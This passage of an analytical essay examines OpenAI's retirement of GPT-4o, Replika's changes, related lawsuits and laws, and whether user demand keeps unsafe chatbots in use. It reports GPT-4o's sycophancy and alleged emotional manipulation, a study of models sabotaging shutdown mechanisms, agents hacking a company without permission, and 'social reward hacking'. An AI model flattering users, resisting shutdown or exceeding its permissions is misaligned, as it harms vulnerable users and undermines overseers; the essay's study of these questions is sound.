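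The notice gave campaigners a deadline to organize around, and the main petition gained thousands of signatures in those two weeks.

But advance notice also removed the complaint OpenAI had found easiest to accept, that the change was sudden. In August the company had admitted that removing GPT-4o suddenly was a mistake, but it had not promised to keep the model forever. By January, OpenAI could say that users had asked for more time and received six months. This would not satisfy users who wanted to keep GPT-4o permanently, but OpenAI no longer had an obvious error to correct.

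### Were the substitutes close enough?

OpenAI's claim that its newer models had caught up is hard to test because the company published no comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on style or warmth, and no figures on how many people used the new controls. The claim is most believable for people who wanted a particular tone. A subscriber who missed GPT-4o's enthusiasm when brainstorming plots, for example, might find that the Friendly style with extra warmth suits her well enough.

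The new settings probably wouldn't satisfy someone who missed a particular companion. The user who said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui" wanted Rui specifically, not just a friendlier chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) also doubted that the settings would be enough for GPT-4o's most loyal users. OpenAI had deliberately ruled out part of what some of them wanted. A model that follows "Respect real-world ties" is supposed to avoid closeness that encourages reliance, whatever style the user selects.

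OpenAI was also changing the substitutes as people moved to them. Three days before the retirement, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to be "more measured and grounded in tone", a change that people who missed GPT-4o were unlikely to want. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, only 26 days after GPT-4o. Developers had the same problem, because OpenAI shut down gpt-5.1-chat-latest, its recommended replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest, in July.

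The substitutes may have led many people to stop choosing GPT-4o but done little for those who kept protesting. That would explain why a smaller group could protest more loudly in February.

### What OpenAI learned from six months of usage

By February 2026, OpenAI knew how many people would choose GPT-4o over GPT-5. It couldn't have known this six months earlier, when Altman reversed the first removal after 26 hours, because GPT-4o had been the default until the day before.

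Only 0.1 percent were still choosing GPT-4o each day, which made a second reversal much less pressing. Depending on what that figure is a share of, it represents between about 50,000 and 900,000 people a day. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost between $1 million and $18 million a month. The real loss would presumably have been smaller, because some people who threatened to leave would have stayed.

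Campaigners objected that OpenAI had helped to produce the low number. In the February petition for the weights, they pointed out that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of what people wanted. It matters less for predicting what OpenAI would do, because the company was deciding whether to keep serving the people who still used GPT-4o, regardless of why so few remained.

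OpenAI has retired a series of other models for similar reasons, which supports low usage as an explanation. It usually kept them available to developers for longer. The dates below come from its release notes and deprecation pages, and OpenAI announced some of them in advance.

| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 (version that followed ChatGPT); 23 October 2026 and 14 January 2027 (dated versions) |
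| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | 23 July 2026 (chat version); 11 December 2026 (main version) |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 23 July 2026 (chat version); 1 April 2027 (main version) |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 14 July 2025 |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

OpenAI also cited limited usage when it retired GPT-4.5, another legacy model that only paying users could select, but GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for more than four months after GPT-4o left. If limited usage were the only reason for both retirements, GPT-4.5 must have been popular enough, or valuable enough to customers on OpenAI's expensive plans, to justify its high running costs for those extra months. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show this.

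GPT-5.1 had no troubled history, yet OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT after about four months. By 2026, then, it was normal for OpenAI to remove a model as old as GPT-4o, and keeping it would have needed a special reason.

### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in late August 2025, about two weeks after GPT-4o's return. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI designed the model to foster dependence and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

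Lawyers filed seven more suits together in November. Four concern suicides, and the plaintiffs in the other three say ChatGPT caused them serious psychological harm. According to 量子位, the central claim is that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. Further cases followed, and in February 2026 Futurism's report on the retirement mentioned numerous suicides and one murder that people had linked to this kind of attachment, and said the lawsuits were still in progress.

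These are allegations, and when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, no court had decided whether the model caused any of these deaths. A complaint presents the most damaging parts of a conversation history that may contain thousands of messages.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations and that its safeguards were less effective in long conversations. It said in the same post that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore believed it had a safer model while it was still selling access to GPT-4o, though this doesn't establish that GPT-4o caused a death.

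### Did the lawsuits decide the matter?

The timing offers some support for this explanation. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back before the Raines sued, and by February it was defending a series of cases, which gave it an obvious reason to welcome a decline in the model's use. It also had a good reason not to mention the lawsuits in its announcement, since plaintiffs would quote anything that sounded like an admission. Its silence therefore tells us very little about whether the lawsuits influenced the decision.

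Other facts fit less well with the idea that OpenAI urgently wanted to limit its legal exposure. It could have removed GPT-4o in September, or in November when the seven cases were filed together, but it kept the model for months and added a router. It gave developers three months' notice before removing chatgpt-4o-latest, the standard minimum for that kind of model, although its current policy allows a faster shutdown for safety reasons. GPT-4o also stayed in business customers' custom chatbots for seven weeks after subscribers lost it.

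Retiring GPT-4o couldn't get rid of the existing lawsuits, which are about conversations that had already taken place. It could only prevent new ones.

The lawsuits may better explain why OpenAI didn't reverse the retirement than why it retired GPT-4o. Restoring a model after removing it requires a new decision, unlike leaving it in the menu. If another user had died after GPT-4o was restored, the family's lawyers could have argued that OpenAI had brought back a model it knew to be worse in emergencies. OpenAI's lawyers might plausibly have advised against taking that risk. This is speculation, as nobody outside the company has described such a conversation, but it doesn't conflict with the reasons OpenAI gave for the retirement, including low usage, which meant the company had little to lose by removing the model.

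### The new laws on companion chatbots

New laws also took effect between the two retirements, but they explain little about why the second was not reversed. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to have a way of detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thinking, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. It also adds protections for children, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

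California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It probably includes ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it mainly as a companion.

Neither law bans a warm or even a sycophantic chatbot, and neither required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, just as the Italian order had not required Luka to remove erotic roleplay. Most of the laws' requirements, such as reminders and crisis procedures, apply to the service around the model, and OpenAI would have to meet them with GPT-5.2 as well. California's right to sue did increase the legal risk of mishandling a conversation with a suicidal user, which would count against a model that was worse at recognizing such conversations. China's rules on humanlike chatbots came into force in July 2026, five months after the retirement, and OpenAI doesn't offer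 ChatGPT in China.

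## Should a company restore behavior it thinks harmful because users want it?

Outside Italy, Luka could legally bring back the old Replika, and OpenAI could legally restore GPT-4o or keep it off the model menu. Each company had to decide what it owed the users who wanted the old chatbot back.

Luka and OpenAI each had some reason to think that what these users wanted was bad for at least some of them. Luka had said that it couldn't make an unfiltered chatbot safe for everyone. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model that replaced it. But neither company had evidence that the old version harmed most of the people who wanted it back, which makes the question difficult.

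### What Altman wrote about attachment

On 11 August 2025, three days after he promised to restore GPT-4o, Altman published a long post on X about people's attachment to particular models. He described it as his current thinking and not yet OpenAI's official position. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, copied the post in full.

He wrote that most users can tell reality from role-play but a small percentage can't, and that ChatGPT shouldn't reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He considered that an easy case and worried more about subtler ones. Many people use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, which he thought could be very good for them. He thought OpenAI could be proud if these users got good advice, made progress toward their own goals and grew more satisfied with their lives over the years, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. But he thought it would be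 bad if users felt better after talking while unknowingly moving away from their long-term well-being, or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt they couldn't.

On this view, reliance is harmful only if it makes the user's life worse by her own standards. This is more permissive than the rule OpenAI added to its Model Spec in October, which discourages emotional reliance whatever the user wants. By February 2026, Altman sounded more concerned. According to Fortune, he said on a podcast a week before GPT-4o's second retirement that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and that people now had to worry about them more.

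His general principle in August was to "treat adult users like adults", which he said would sometimes mean "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". A protester quoted by Lai found that attitude insulting and compared the removal of GPT-4o to a "tyrant parent" yanking the plate away and saying, "No, you don't know what you ..."

Altman's principle is easier to defend if OpenAI pushes back only in conversation, which leaves the decision to the user. The novelist can still resign after ChatGPT's warning that two months of savings won't be enough, but she can't keep using the model she prefers once OpenAI removes it.

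Altman was optimistic partly because ChatGPT can ask users how they are doing with their short-term and long-term goals. That would help with someone who wants to use ChatGPT less and can't, because she knows she has a problem. It would help less if her priorities were changing without her noticing, since she would report that all is well. OpenAI would have to compare her answers over time. She might say in January that she wants to see more of her sister, and in December that her sister no longer matters to her, though the reason might be something her sister did rather than her use of ChatGPT.

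### The case for restoring it

The protesters' simplest argument is that adults may choose their own companions. People stay friends with flatterers and marry against their families' advice, and few people think a company should stop them for their own good. If talking to GPT-4o or a Replika companion like Lily Rose does any harm, most of it falls on the user. One Keep4o user in Lai's sample insisted that the connection between humans and AI was "a bond that matters", not a bug or a flaw.

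Some advocates even object to research on the subject. Conscious Artifact's *Regulating Attachment* urges people with AI companions to avoid a University of Missouri study of love for AI companions and ways to regulate it, which OpenAI funded with a $100,000 grant. It presents the study as a threat to emotional autonomy. That objection seems too broad, because someone who wants to use ChatGPT less and can't might welcome a technique that worked. The objection would be more reasonable if OpenAI used the technique on people who hadn't asked for it.

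A more serious objection to the argument from autonomy is that users' right to choose among the products companies offer doesn't oblige a company to offer a particular one. A bookshop that stops selling a novel hasn't stopped anyone from reading it. But readers can buy the novel elsewhere, whereas only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o.

*Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (Ciriello et al., 2024) identifies three tensions in the Replika case: the Companionship-Alienation Irony, the Autonomy-Control Paradox and the Utility-Ethicality Dilemma. Lai summarizes the second as a conflict between the user's autonomy and the provider's control. Butterworth could choose Lily Rose's name, hair and status as his wife, but Luka could change how she treated him. This is a strong argument for letting people take as much of their companion as possible when they leave, but a weaker one for saying the company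 must keep providing it.

A company that encouraged users' attachment has less freedom than a bookshop to withdraw something it thinks harmful. Luka, the maker of Replika, sold a chatbot "spouse" by annual subscription. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticizes.

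OpenAI did less to invite attachment, but it knew that users were becoming attached. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post that OpenAI shared, Jang wrote that more and more people were saying that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to "someone", and guessed that such bonds would deepen. Lai argues that companies that deliberately cultivate companion-like personas take on obligations about how users' relationships with them end.

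A company does seem to have an obligation about how it ends these relationships, but that doesn't oblige it to continue them. Suppose a drug company discovers that a sleeping pill it promoted heavily makes some patients dependent. It owes those patients a way to come off the pill gradually, and perhaps compensation, but not a lifetime's supply, and it shouldn't start new patients on the pill. The comparison is somewhat unfair to chatbots, because nobody has shown that the typical attached user is worse off. Users have a stronger claim to keep what the company sold them when the evidence of harm is weaker.

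Protesters also argued that suddenly removing the behavior harms people who have come to depend on the chatbot. Replika users told PC Gamer that their simulated relationships had become mental health lifelines. In August 2025 a Reddit user quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* blamed OpenAI's changes for a relapse into an eating disorder, and wrote that people who relied completely on ChatGPT were "gonna feel more alone than ever and then what?" OpenAI had no answer ready to that question, and a company that makes such changes without warning leaves itself no time to prepare one.

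But as an argument for permanent restoration, this has the awkward implication that the more dependent a company makes its users, the stronger its duty to keep them dependent. Knox (2025) counts vulnerability to a product's withdrawal, and the lack of any natural endpoint to the relationship, among the harmful traits of AI companions. If so, the pain of removal is partly a result of how the company built the product, and a gradual ending might avoid much of it.

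Finally, users know about benefits that the company doesn't measure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it began working with MIT in 2024, after launching a more humanlike voice that testers had told "I'll miss you" when their work ended. A sycophancy test doesn't measure whether GPT-4o got a depressed man out of bed, and he may be the only person who knows that it did.

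He can reliably report benefits he feels, but users are less reliable about costs that build slowly or fall on other people. The novelist can describe how much better she feels after a night of writing with GPT-4o, but her sister may have a clearer idea of how often she cancels dinner.

### The case against restoring it

Kirk and colleagues argue that when someone talks to a chatbot for months, the relationship changes both what she wants and how she judges what she gets. Her wants are therefore not fixed before she uses the product, as companies usually assume when they try to find out what users want and serve it. The researchers call for "socioaffective alignment", which means making an AI system serve people's goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life keep influencing each other.

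In a hypothetical example, a new user rates candid answers 7 out of 10 and flattering ones 6. After six months with a flattering chatbot, she rates candid answers 5 and flattering ones 8. Both sets of ratings are sincere. If the company then asks her whether it should restore the flattering version, she will say yes, partly because six months of flattery changed her preferences.

Kirk and colleagues call the risk "social reward hacking". In AI research, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In the social version, a chatbot's warmth or flattery changes a user's preferences in ways that bring longer conversations or better ratings but harm her long-term well-being. They suggest this may be most worrying when it is unintended, because then nobody is looking for it.

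The Keep4o campaign offers ambiguous evidence that a chatbot can create demand for itself. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that he had received quite a few messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and that GPT-4o had clearly written many of them (Kellogg copied this post too). But people use ChatGPT to write all sorts of letters, and these senders may have known what they wanted before they asked for help with the wording. The four-week trials of relationship-seeking models are much better evidence, because people in them came to want AI companionship more while enjoying it less.

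Still, the things people prefer often helped to create the preference. People come to love opera by hearing it, and a woman's love for her husband isn't suspect just because he helped to cause it. Kirk and colleagues suggest a way to tell which preferences are suspect when they describe dynamics that users "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". A user who learns how ratings and A/B tests shaped GPT-4o, and wants it anyway, passes this test. OpenAI had publicly explained the sycophantic update months before the protests, so some protesters probably did know and want it anyway, though we can't tell how many from a petition.

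People may also later regret what pleases them now. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between a person's present and future selves, and they raise two other dilemmas. One is how someone can decide for herself when her relationship with the AI keeps changing what she wants. The other is how to weigh a good AI companion against her ties to other people.

In *A.I., All Too Human A.I*, Ciriello, Chen and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about combining AI companionship with human ties, and consider the tension between companionship and alienation irreconcilable. They want regulators to act before AI companions repeat and amplify the harms of social media.

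A company trying to protect a user's future self cannot ask her what she will want, so it has to guess and may be wrong. A woman who loses her chatbot companion in 2026 could still resent the loss in 2030. It would be fairer to let her set limits in advance, for example by asking the chatbot to say something whenever two weeks pass without her mentioning a friend. Kirk and colleagues also want chatbots to use this kind of rational persuasion only if the user seeks it.

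None of this settles what a company should do about sixteen-year-olds or adults in crisis. They use the same app as everyone else, and the company often can't tell which users they are. Protesters can reply that the company should protect these people directly, with age checks and crisis safeguards, instead of taking the chatbot away from everyone. That reply is good to the extent that the safeguards work, but anyone who makes it has to accept something like ChatGPT's router, which many Keep4o supporters hated.

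The last argument against restoring the behavior is that the company profits from the user choice it claims to respect. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions promise intimacy and connection but rule out a genuinely reciprocal relationship, and that companies turn intimacy into a commodity. If they are right, a company that restores a companion in the name of users' freedom is again selling them a false promise.

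Windows Central noted that charging $20 a month for GPT-4o left many vulnerable users without it. When Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT, he again spoke of treating adults like adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

OpenAI's answer, according to The Decoder, is that it doesn't try to maximize engagement. It says the real test is whether people come back feeling that they are making progress, and that people will voluntarily pay for something helpful. It also planned to remind people to take breaks during long sessions. The reminders are sensible, but someone with a harmful attachment could also come back feeling that they are making progress.

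A profit motive doesn't make it wrong to restore a model, and removing an old one can save money too. But respect for users' choices is more convincing when it costs the company money. OpenAI would have had a better claim to be acting on principle if it had also restored GPT-4o for free users.

### Six remedies and two users

A company doesn't have to choose between restoring everything and restoring nothing. It has several partial remedies, which protect different people.

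| Remedy | Whom it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Attached users, who get time to prepare | The behavior continues until the deadline |
| Legacy access for existing users | Attached users, while it lasts | Any slow harm to them continues, and the company has to run an old model |
| Style controls | People who miss a tone more than a particular companion | Extra warmth may bring back some sycophancy |
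| Export of a companion's history | Users who are willing to move | Private conversations may end up with a less careful company |
| Age checks | Minors | Adults lose some privacy, and errors lock some of them out |
| Preserved weights | Future users and researchers, if someone runs the model again | Secure storage, with no benefit to users in the meantime |

Maureen and Kai are invented users of a companion app. Maureen is 63, lives alone, and has talked every evening for four years to a chatbot she calls Tom. Kai is 16 and opened an account last week after a breakup. The company has concluded that its model agrees with people too readily and encourages them to feel that nobody else understands them, so it wants to replace the model with a more candid one.

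With six months' notice, Maureen could at least say goodbye to Tom. One GPT-4o user in Lai's sample, who mourned an AI friend called Hugh, wished for that chance. Platformer argues that companies should give people at least several months' notice, except where a model poses a catastrophic risk. Maureen could also try the new model while Tom was still available, and Lai cites research in which people resisted updates less when they could opt in.

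Six months' notice mostly gives Kai time to become attached to the old model, so the company should close it to new users on the day it announces the change.

The effects of legacy access depend heavily on who qualifies. Luka granted it by sign-up date, so Maureen would keep Tom and Kai would get the new model. OpenAI granted it to paying users, so Kai could have the old model for $20 a month, while Maureen would lose Tom if she couldn't afford the subscription. Luka's rule is clearly better for these two users. It could still harm Maureen in the long run if Tom is part of the reason she hasn't made friends since she began living alone. An end date would limit that harm, but parting with Tom may be harder after five years than after four.

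Style controls would do more for Kai than for Maureen. Maureen could set the new model to be as warm as possible and still find that it wasn't Tom. Kai doesn't miss a particular companion, so the friendliest setting might suit him well. But it would be safe for him only if the company had made the model warmer without making it more likely to agree with him, which seems to take deliberate work.

Maureen might get more from exporting Tom's history. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people already steer ChatGPT to recover their companions after the platform changes. Maureen could try this with the new model or another company's, using her four years of conversations and a description of Tom's manner. Lai recommends archives and ways of carrying parts of a relationship across models for the same reason. This would probably work better if she loves Tom for their shared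 history rather than for the way the old model talked.

Export would also give Maureen some bargaining power. Wu cites Engels's argument that people who can't take their data with them get locked into a service and lose influence when it changes. But Maureen's conversations are probably full of details about her family and neighbors, who never agreed to have them shared. Kai would have only a week of chat to export, and might take it to a company with fewer safeguards.

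Of the remedies in the table, only age checks are designed for Kai. They would do nothing for Maureen's loneliness, but they would remove one reason for taking Tom away from her. They also make mistakes, so they could miss Kai or wrongly flag Maureen. Suppose the app has a million users, 50,000 of them under 18, and the company guesses ages from how people write. If it catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the adults, it misses 5,000 minors and flags 19,000 adults, who must then show identification or lose access. A stricter setting would miss fewer minors but flag more adults.

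Preserving a model's weights would not immediately help Maureen or Kai. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its released models' weights, and it later kept Claude Opus 3 running for subscribers after retiring it. If a company only stores the weights, Maureen can't talk to Tom, but the company can reverse its decision if later research shows that companions like him did people good. If it keeps the model running for subscribers, she can still talk to him, at roughly the cost and risk of legacy access. Publishing the weights would be riskier. If Maureen could find someone to run the model for her, she might never need the company's permission again, but Kai could find a copy with no age check, and the company couldn't withdraw it.

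The best arrangement for these two is probably for the company to close the old model to new users immediately, check ages, let Maureen keep Tom for another year with crisis safeguards and a clear end date, help her export their history, and store the weights. She would still lose him against her will, and might never agree that the company was right. The company would give her more time and a better ending because of her wishes, but it wouldn't let her veto the decision. If it found that the model encouraged suicidal users and that its safeguards didn't reliably stop this, it should remove Tom at once and put its effort into helping her through the loss.

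## Do the two cases show that user demand can keep unsafe AI in use?

OpenAI put GPT-4o back on sale for six months because users demanded it, even though the company's own tests had shown that the model was more sycophantic than its replacement. Some writers on AI safety see this as an early, mild case of a bigger problem, where a company finds that a system is dangerous but can't withdraw it because too many customers want it. The two cases support part of this argument, but they provide little evidence about whether the problem will get worse.

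### The argument and who has made it

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argued in *AI Craziness* that the traits that make GPT-4o unsafe are "also the reasons people want it". In August he had written in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that OpenAI "caved", although he thought the backlash had left it little choice.

Other writers have added to the case. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned companies that users who love a model without limit may turn on the company that replaces it. It also quotes a user called xl8harder, who expected a more exploitative company to give people what they wanted if OpenAI refused. Naito connects attachment to GPT-4o with people's willingness to accept regulation. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* (2026), an opinion essay drafted partly with AI, describes a kind of selection in which companies keep the models that hold users' engagement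 and retire the rest.

Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. A developer finds that a system has a harmful tendency.
2. Users value the system because of that tendency.
3. Those users organize, and many of them pay.
4. The developer therefore keeps the system or brings it back.
5. People will value more capable systems even more, so the pressure will grow.

Mowshowitz doesn't conclude that companies are helpless. He wanted OpenAI either to offer GPT-4o openly to people who opted in, perhaps with a disclaimer, or to announce an end date and remove it. He disliked the company's compromise of selling GPT-4o while quietly routing sensitive messages to other models. OpenAI eventually announced an end date and removed the model.

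### What roon said and how users replied

On 6 November 2025, the OpenAI employee roon posted his personal opinion that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. To AI researchers, "aligned" roughly means that a model's behavior matches what its developers intend or what is good for people. Wu confirmed roon's employer using a July 2026 public statement whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

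A user called Mason Dean compared the post with roon's earlier remark that "the models are alive". Another user, Janus, replied that hoping something dies makes sense only if it is alive. This was partly a joke, but people who thought of GPT-4o as a friend had just seen someone at the only company that could keep it running say they hoped it would die.

*AI Craziness* also quotes Kore, who objected to people calling GPT-4o's users "zombies" under its control, which Kore found dehumanizing and thought was an excuse to ignore those users. But Kore conceded that GPT-4o wasn't the safest model and needed "a stronger spine". Mowshowitz agreed that most of the campaigners were nothing like zombies, though he thought a few were, such as those who kept posting GPT-4o's words verbatim.

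roon was less certain about GPT-4o than his post suggests. He described an "outpouring of messages" from extremely depressed people, who told him that talking to a chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, kept them from somewhere darker. He thought this was probably good, unless the chatbot was taking the place of something better in the long term, and that it was basically impossible to tell from a distance.

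### Had the companies found the behavior harmful?

Both companies had evidence of harmful chatbot behavior, but neither removed that behavior purely for safety. We therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would still have restored GPT-4o in response to user demand if it had announced that the model was too dangerous to offer.

It is also debatable how unsafe GPT-4o was. It did clearly worse than GPT-5 on sycophancy, but when Keeman and Keeman combined their six safety measures into one score, GPT-4o got 9.07 out of 10 and GPT-5-mini got 9.20, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Platformer, the Wall Street Journal analyzed 96,000 ChatGPT chats that people had posted online and found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. The chats weren't a random sample and weren't all with GPT-4o, but they suggest that the worst failures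 were rare. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, however, so even a rare failure could affect many people.

A company can sometimes please its customers and reduce harm at the same time. The people who complained about Replika's sexual messages were mostly not the ones who wanted them back. Luka could therefore satisfy existing users and still keep sexual content away from newcomers, which is roughly what it did by setting a cutoff date.

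### Was the harmful trait the popular one?

Cheng and colleagues' experiments support Mowshowitz's claim to some extent, because people rated sycophantic answers higher and trusted the chatbot more. Mowshowitz also quotes a user called snav, who offered an explanation specific to GPT-4o. In snav's view, GPT-4o built up a detailed picture of the user and presented it back with great confidence, in terms that flattered the user as much as possible and hid the gaps. This could be useful to people who knew what GPT-4o was doing but was risky for those who didn't, because GPT-4o wouldn't question the picture unless asked. If snav is right, the same behavior produced both the insight people loved and the flattery that misled them, but this is one user's hypothesis.

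Others valued things that are hard to call harmful. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes a user named Moll, who said GPT-4o had been a calming presence during rocket attacks. A Reddit user complained that everyone assumed people missed the excessive praise, when many missed GPT-4o's creative writing. The user who lost Rui might have wanted him back even if GPT-4o had not flattered its users.

The obvious test would be to offer GPT-4o's supporters the original and a version that was less sycophantic but otherwise identical, without telling them which was which. But OpenAI may not be able to make the second version. In The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's personality can't be recreated*, roon explains that a model's personality can change with every training run, even on the same data, because training is partly random. Retraining GPT-4o to flatter less would therefore probably have changed other things people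 loved about it.

### What did the pressure achieve?

OpenAI had some reason to connect GPT-4o with paying customers. Wu cites estimates by the app research firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22 percent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached a record $20.3 million that month. But people who subscribed that week had barely used the model, so they couldn't have been attached to it yet.

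The August 2025 protest clearly worked, bringing GPT-4o back within about a day. A larger protest the following February failed, probably because few people still chose the model. Organized, paying users can therefore get a model back, but they can't necessarily keep it. Both restorations were also partial. Luka's covered a group of users that could only shrink, while OpenAI put GPT-4o behind a paywall and soon added a router.

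Still, GPT-4o was on the menu for 185 days after 12 August, which is a long time. If between 50,000 and 900,000 people chose it each day, that is about 9 million to 167 million person-days of use. The true figure may be higher, because the estimate uses January's daily numbers and more people probably chose GPT-4o in August. Most of those conversations were presumably harmless, but the same delay would be much more serious with a more dangerous system.

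In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior, and accepted in the same post that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret user feedback correctly. The promise might have prevented GPT-4o's return in August, but it didn't clearly apply because bringing back an old model isn't a launch. A company could close that gap by running the same checks before restoring a model as before releasing it.

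User pressure doesn't always favor the less safe model, as the complaints about the April update showed. The update, HH, is also some evidence against the idea that the most engaging models survive, because it won its A/B test but lasted less than a week.

The pressure may have had its widest effect on the newer models. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer for everyone on 15 August, and in January it said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 reflected what people had liked about GPT-4o. When Altman first promised a warmer GPT-5, *GPT-5s Are Alive* predicted that "the sycophant really is going to make a comeback". OpenAI denied this but published no scores, so outsiders would have struggled to notice a small increase in sycophancy. Any increase would have reached even the free users who never got GPT-4o back. But OpenAI was also training its newer models to discourage emotional reliance, so it wasn't giving users everything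 they asked for.

### Will better models make the pressure stronger?

The two cases give little support to the idea that people will fight harder to keep more capable systems. In August 2025, users defended GPT-4o against GPT-5, which did better on most tests. Replika's chatbots of early 2023 were far less capable than either model, and users grieved for them too. People also held a funeral for Claude 3 after Anthropic had released its successor.

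How long people have had a model may matter more. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, while GPT-5.1 was gone after about four months. If companies keep replacing models that quickly, fewer people will have time to get attached to any one model. Better memory could have the opposite effect by helping people form a bond sooner. But it could also let a companion survive a change of model mostly intact, which would give users less reason to fight for the old model.

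### Did GPT-4o defend itself?

A company can train a model in a style that people come to love, and those people may then defend it for their own reasons, even if the model has no goal about its own future and no information about its retirement. A model that sought its own preservation would instead act to avoid being shut down, for example because it couldn't otherwise finish a task. A joke quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* called GPT-4o the first AI to survive "by creating loyal soldiers", which makes it sound as though GPT-4o recruited its defenders on purpose.

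*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that in experiments several models, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. The Replika and GPT-4o cases can be explained without such resistance. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the April update, recalls the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2021 distinction between "sycophants", which tell users what they want to hear, and "schemers", which only pretend to be useful. GPT-4o's known faults fit Cotra's description of sycophants.

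Flattery could even explain the pleas for GPT-4o's return that the model itself seemed to have written. If a distressed user told GPT-4o that OpenAI was about to kill it and asked for help, a sycophantic model would agree that this was terrible and draft a plea, just as it might draft the novelist's resignation letter.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot. Many posted the persona's manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, or shared prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats. The vast majority of the cases she found had started with GPT-4o. She considers most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the chatbot reinforced the user's false beliefs, but she notes that parasites in nature usually harm their hosts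 without intending to.

The cases became much more common at the start of April 2025, so Lopez suspects the 27 March update more than the notorious one a month later. If she is right, the rollback to a late-March version may have left the cause in place. But her evidence is mostly timing. She was also looking for unusual accounts, so she can't tell from her search how common they were.

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* develops her comparison. Douglas argues that a pattern of text and ideas spreads much as a virus does, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona can therefore seem kind and honest while the pattern behind it spreads in a way that harms people. He predicts that patterns that spread through public posts will become more harmful than those that depend on long private relationships, because a relationship lasts only while the user can keep it going. He wrote that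 if the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

A much simpler explanation, suggested by a commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, is that these users may think they are helping sentient beings in danger. They may be wrong, but people often campaign out of mistaken sympathy without anyone controlling them.

An experiment could show whether a model's trained style leads people to defend it. A company could randomly assign volunteers to use either a relationship-seeking version or an equally capable but more reserved one for several months, then tell everyone that their version was being retired. If the first group objected more, signed more petitions and offered more money to keep theirs, the style would be the likely cause. Kirk and colleagues' trials have shown that a relationship-seeking style can increase attachment, but attachment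 doesn't always lead people to campaign.

To test whether GPT-4o was protecting itself, researchers could tell it in some conversations that it was about to be retired, and in others that an unrelated model was, without the user expressing any feelings about the retirement. If GPT-4o urged people to protest only its own retirement, flattery would be a poor explanation, although the model might still be imitating stories about AI. Researchers can run this test on the old versions in the API until OpenAI shuts them down, but none of those is the version that people loved in 2025.

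### What if the harm falls on other people?

Most of the people at risk from Replika and GPT-4o had chosen to use them, although some were minors and some of the harm fell on friends and family. The argument would be more worrying if it applied to systems that benefit their users but harm other people.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) lists GPT-4o's sycophancy as one of three "warning shots" from OpenAI. In a second, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without its permission during a test of their hacking skills. The post attributes both to careless training, though its author later told readers to discount much of the post. No customers had campaigned for those agents, so the hacking incident isn't evidence about user demand.

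A more relevant hypothetical case is a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. The developer discovers that the system rejects thousands of people who would have repaid, but the bank likes it because it also rejects nearly everyone who would have defaulted. The harmful tendency is again part of what the customer values. But the people harmed don't use the system and may not know it exists, so they can't expose the fault the way ChatGPT's users did in April 2025.

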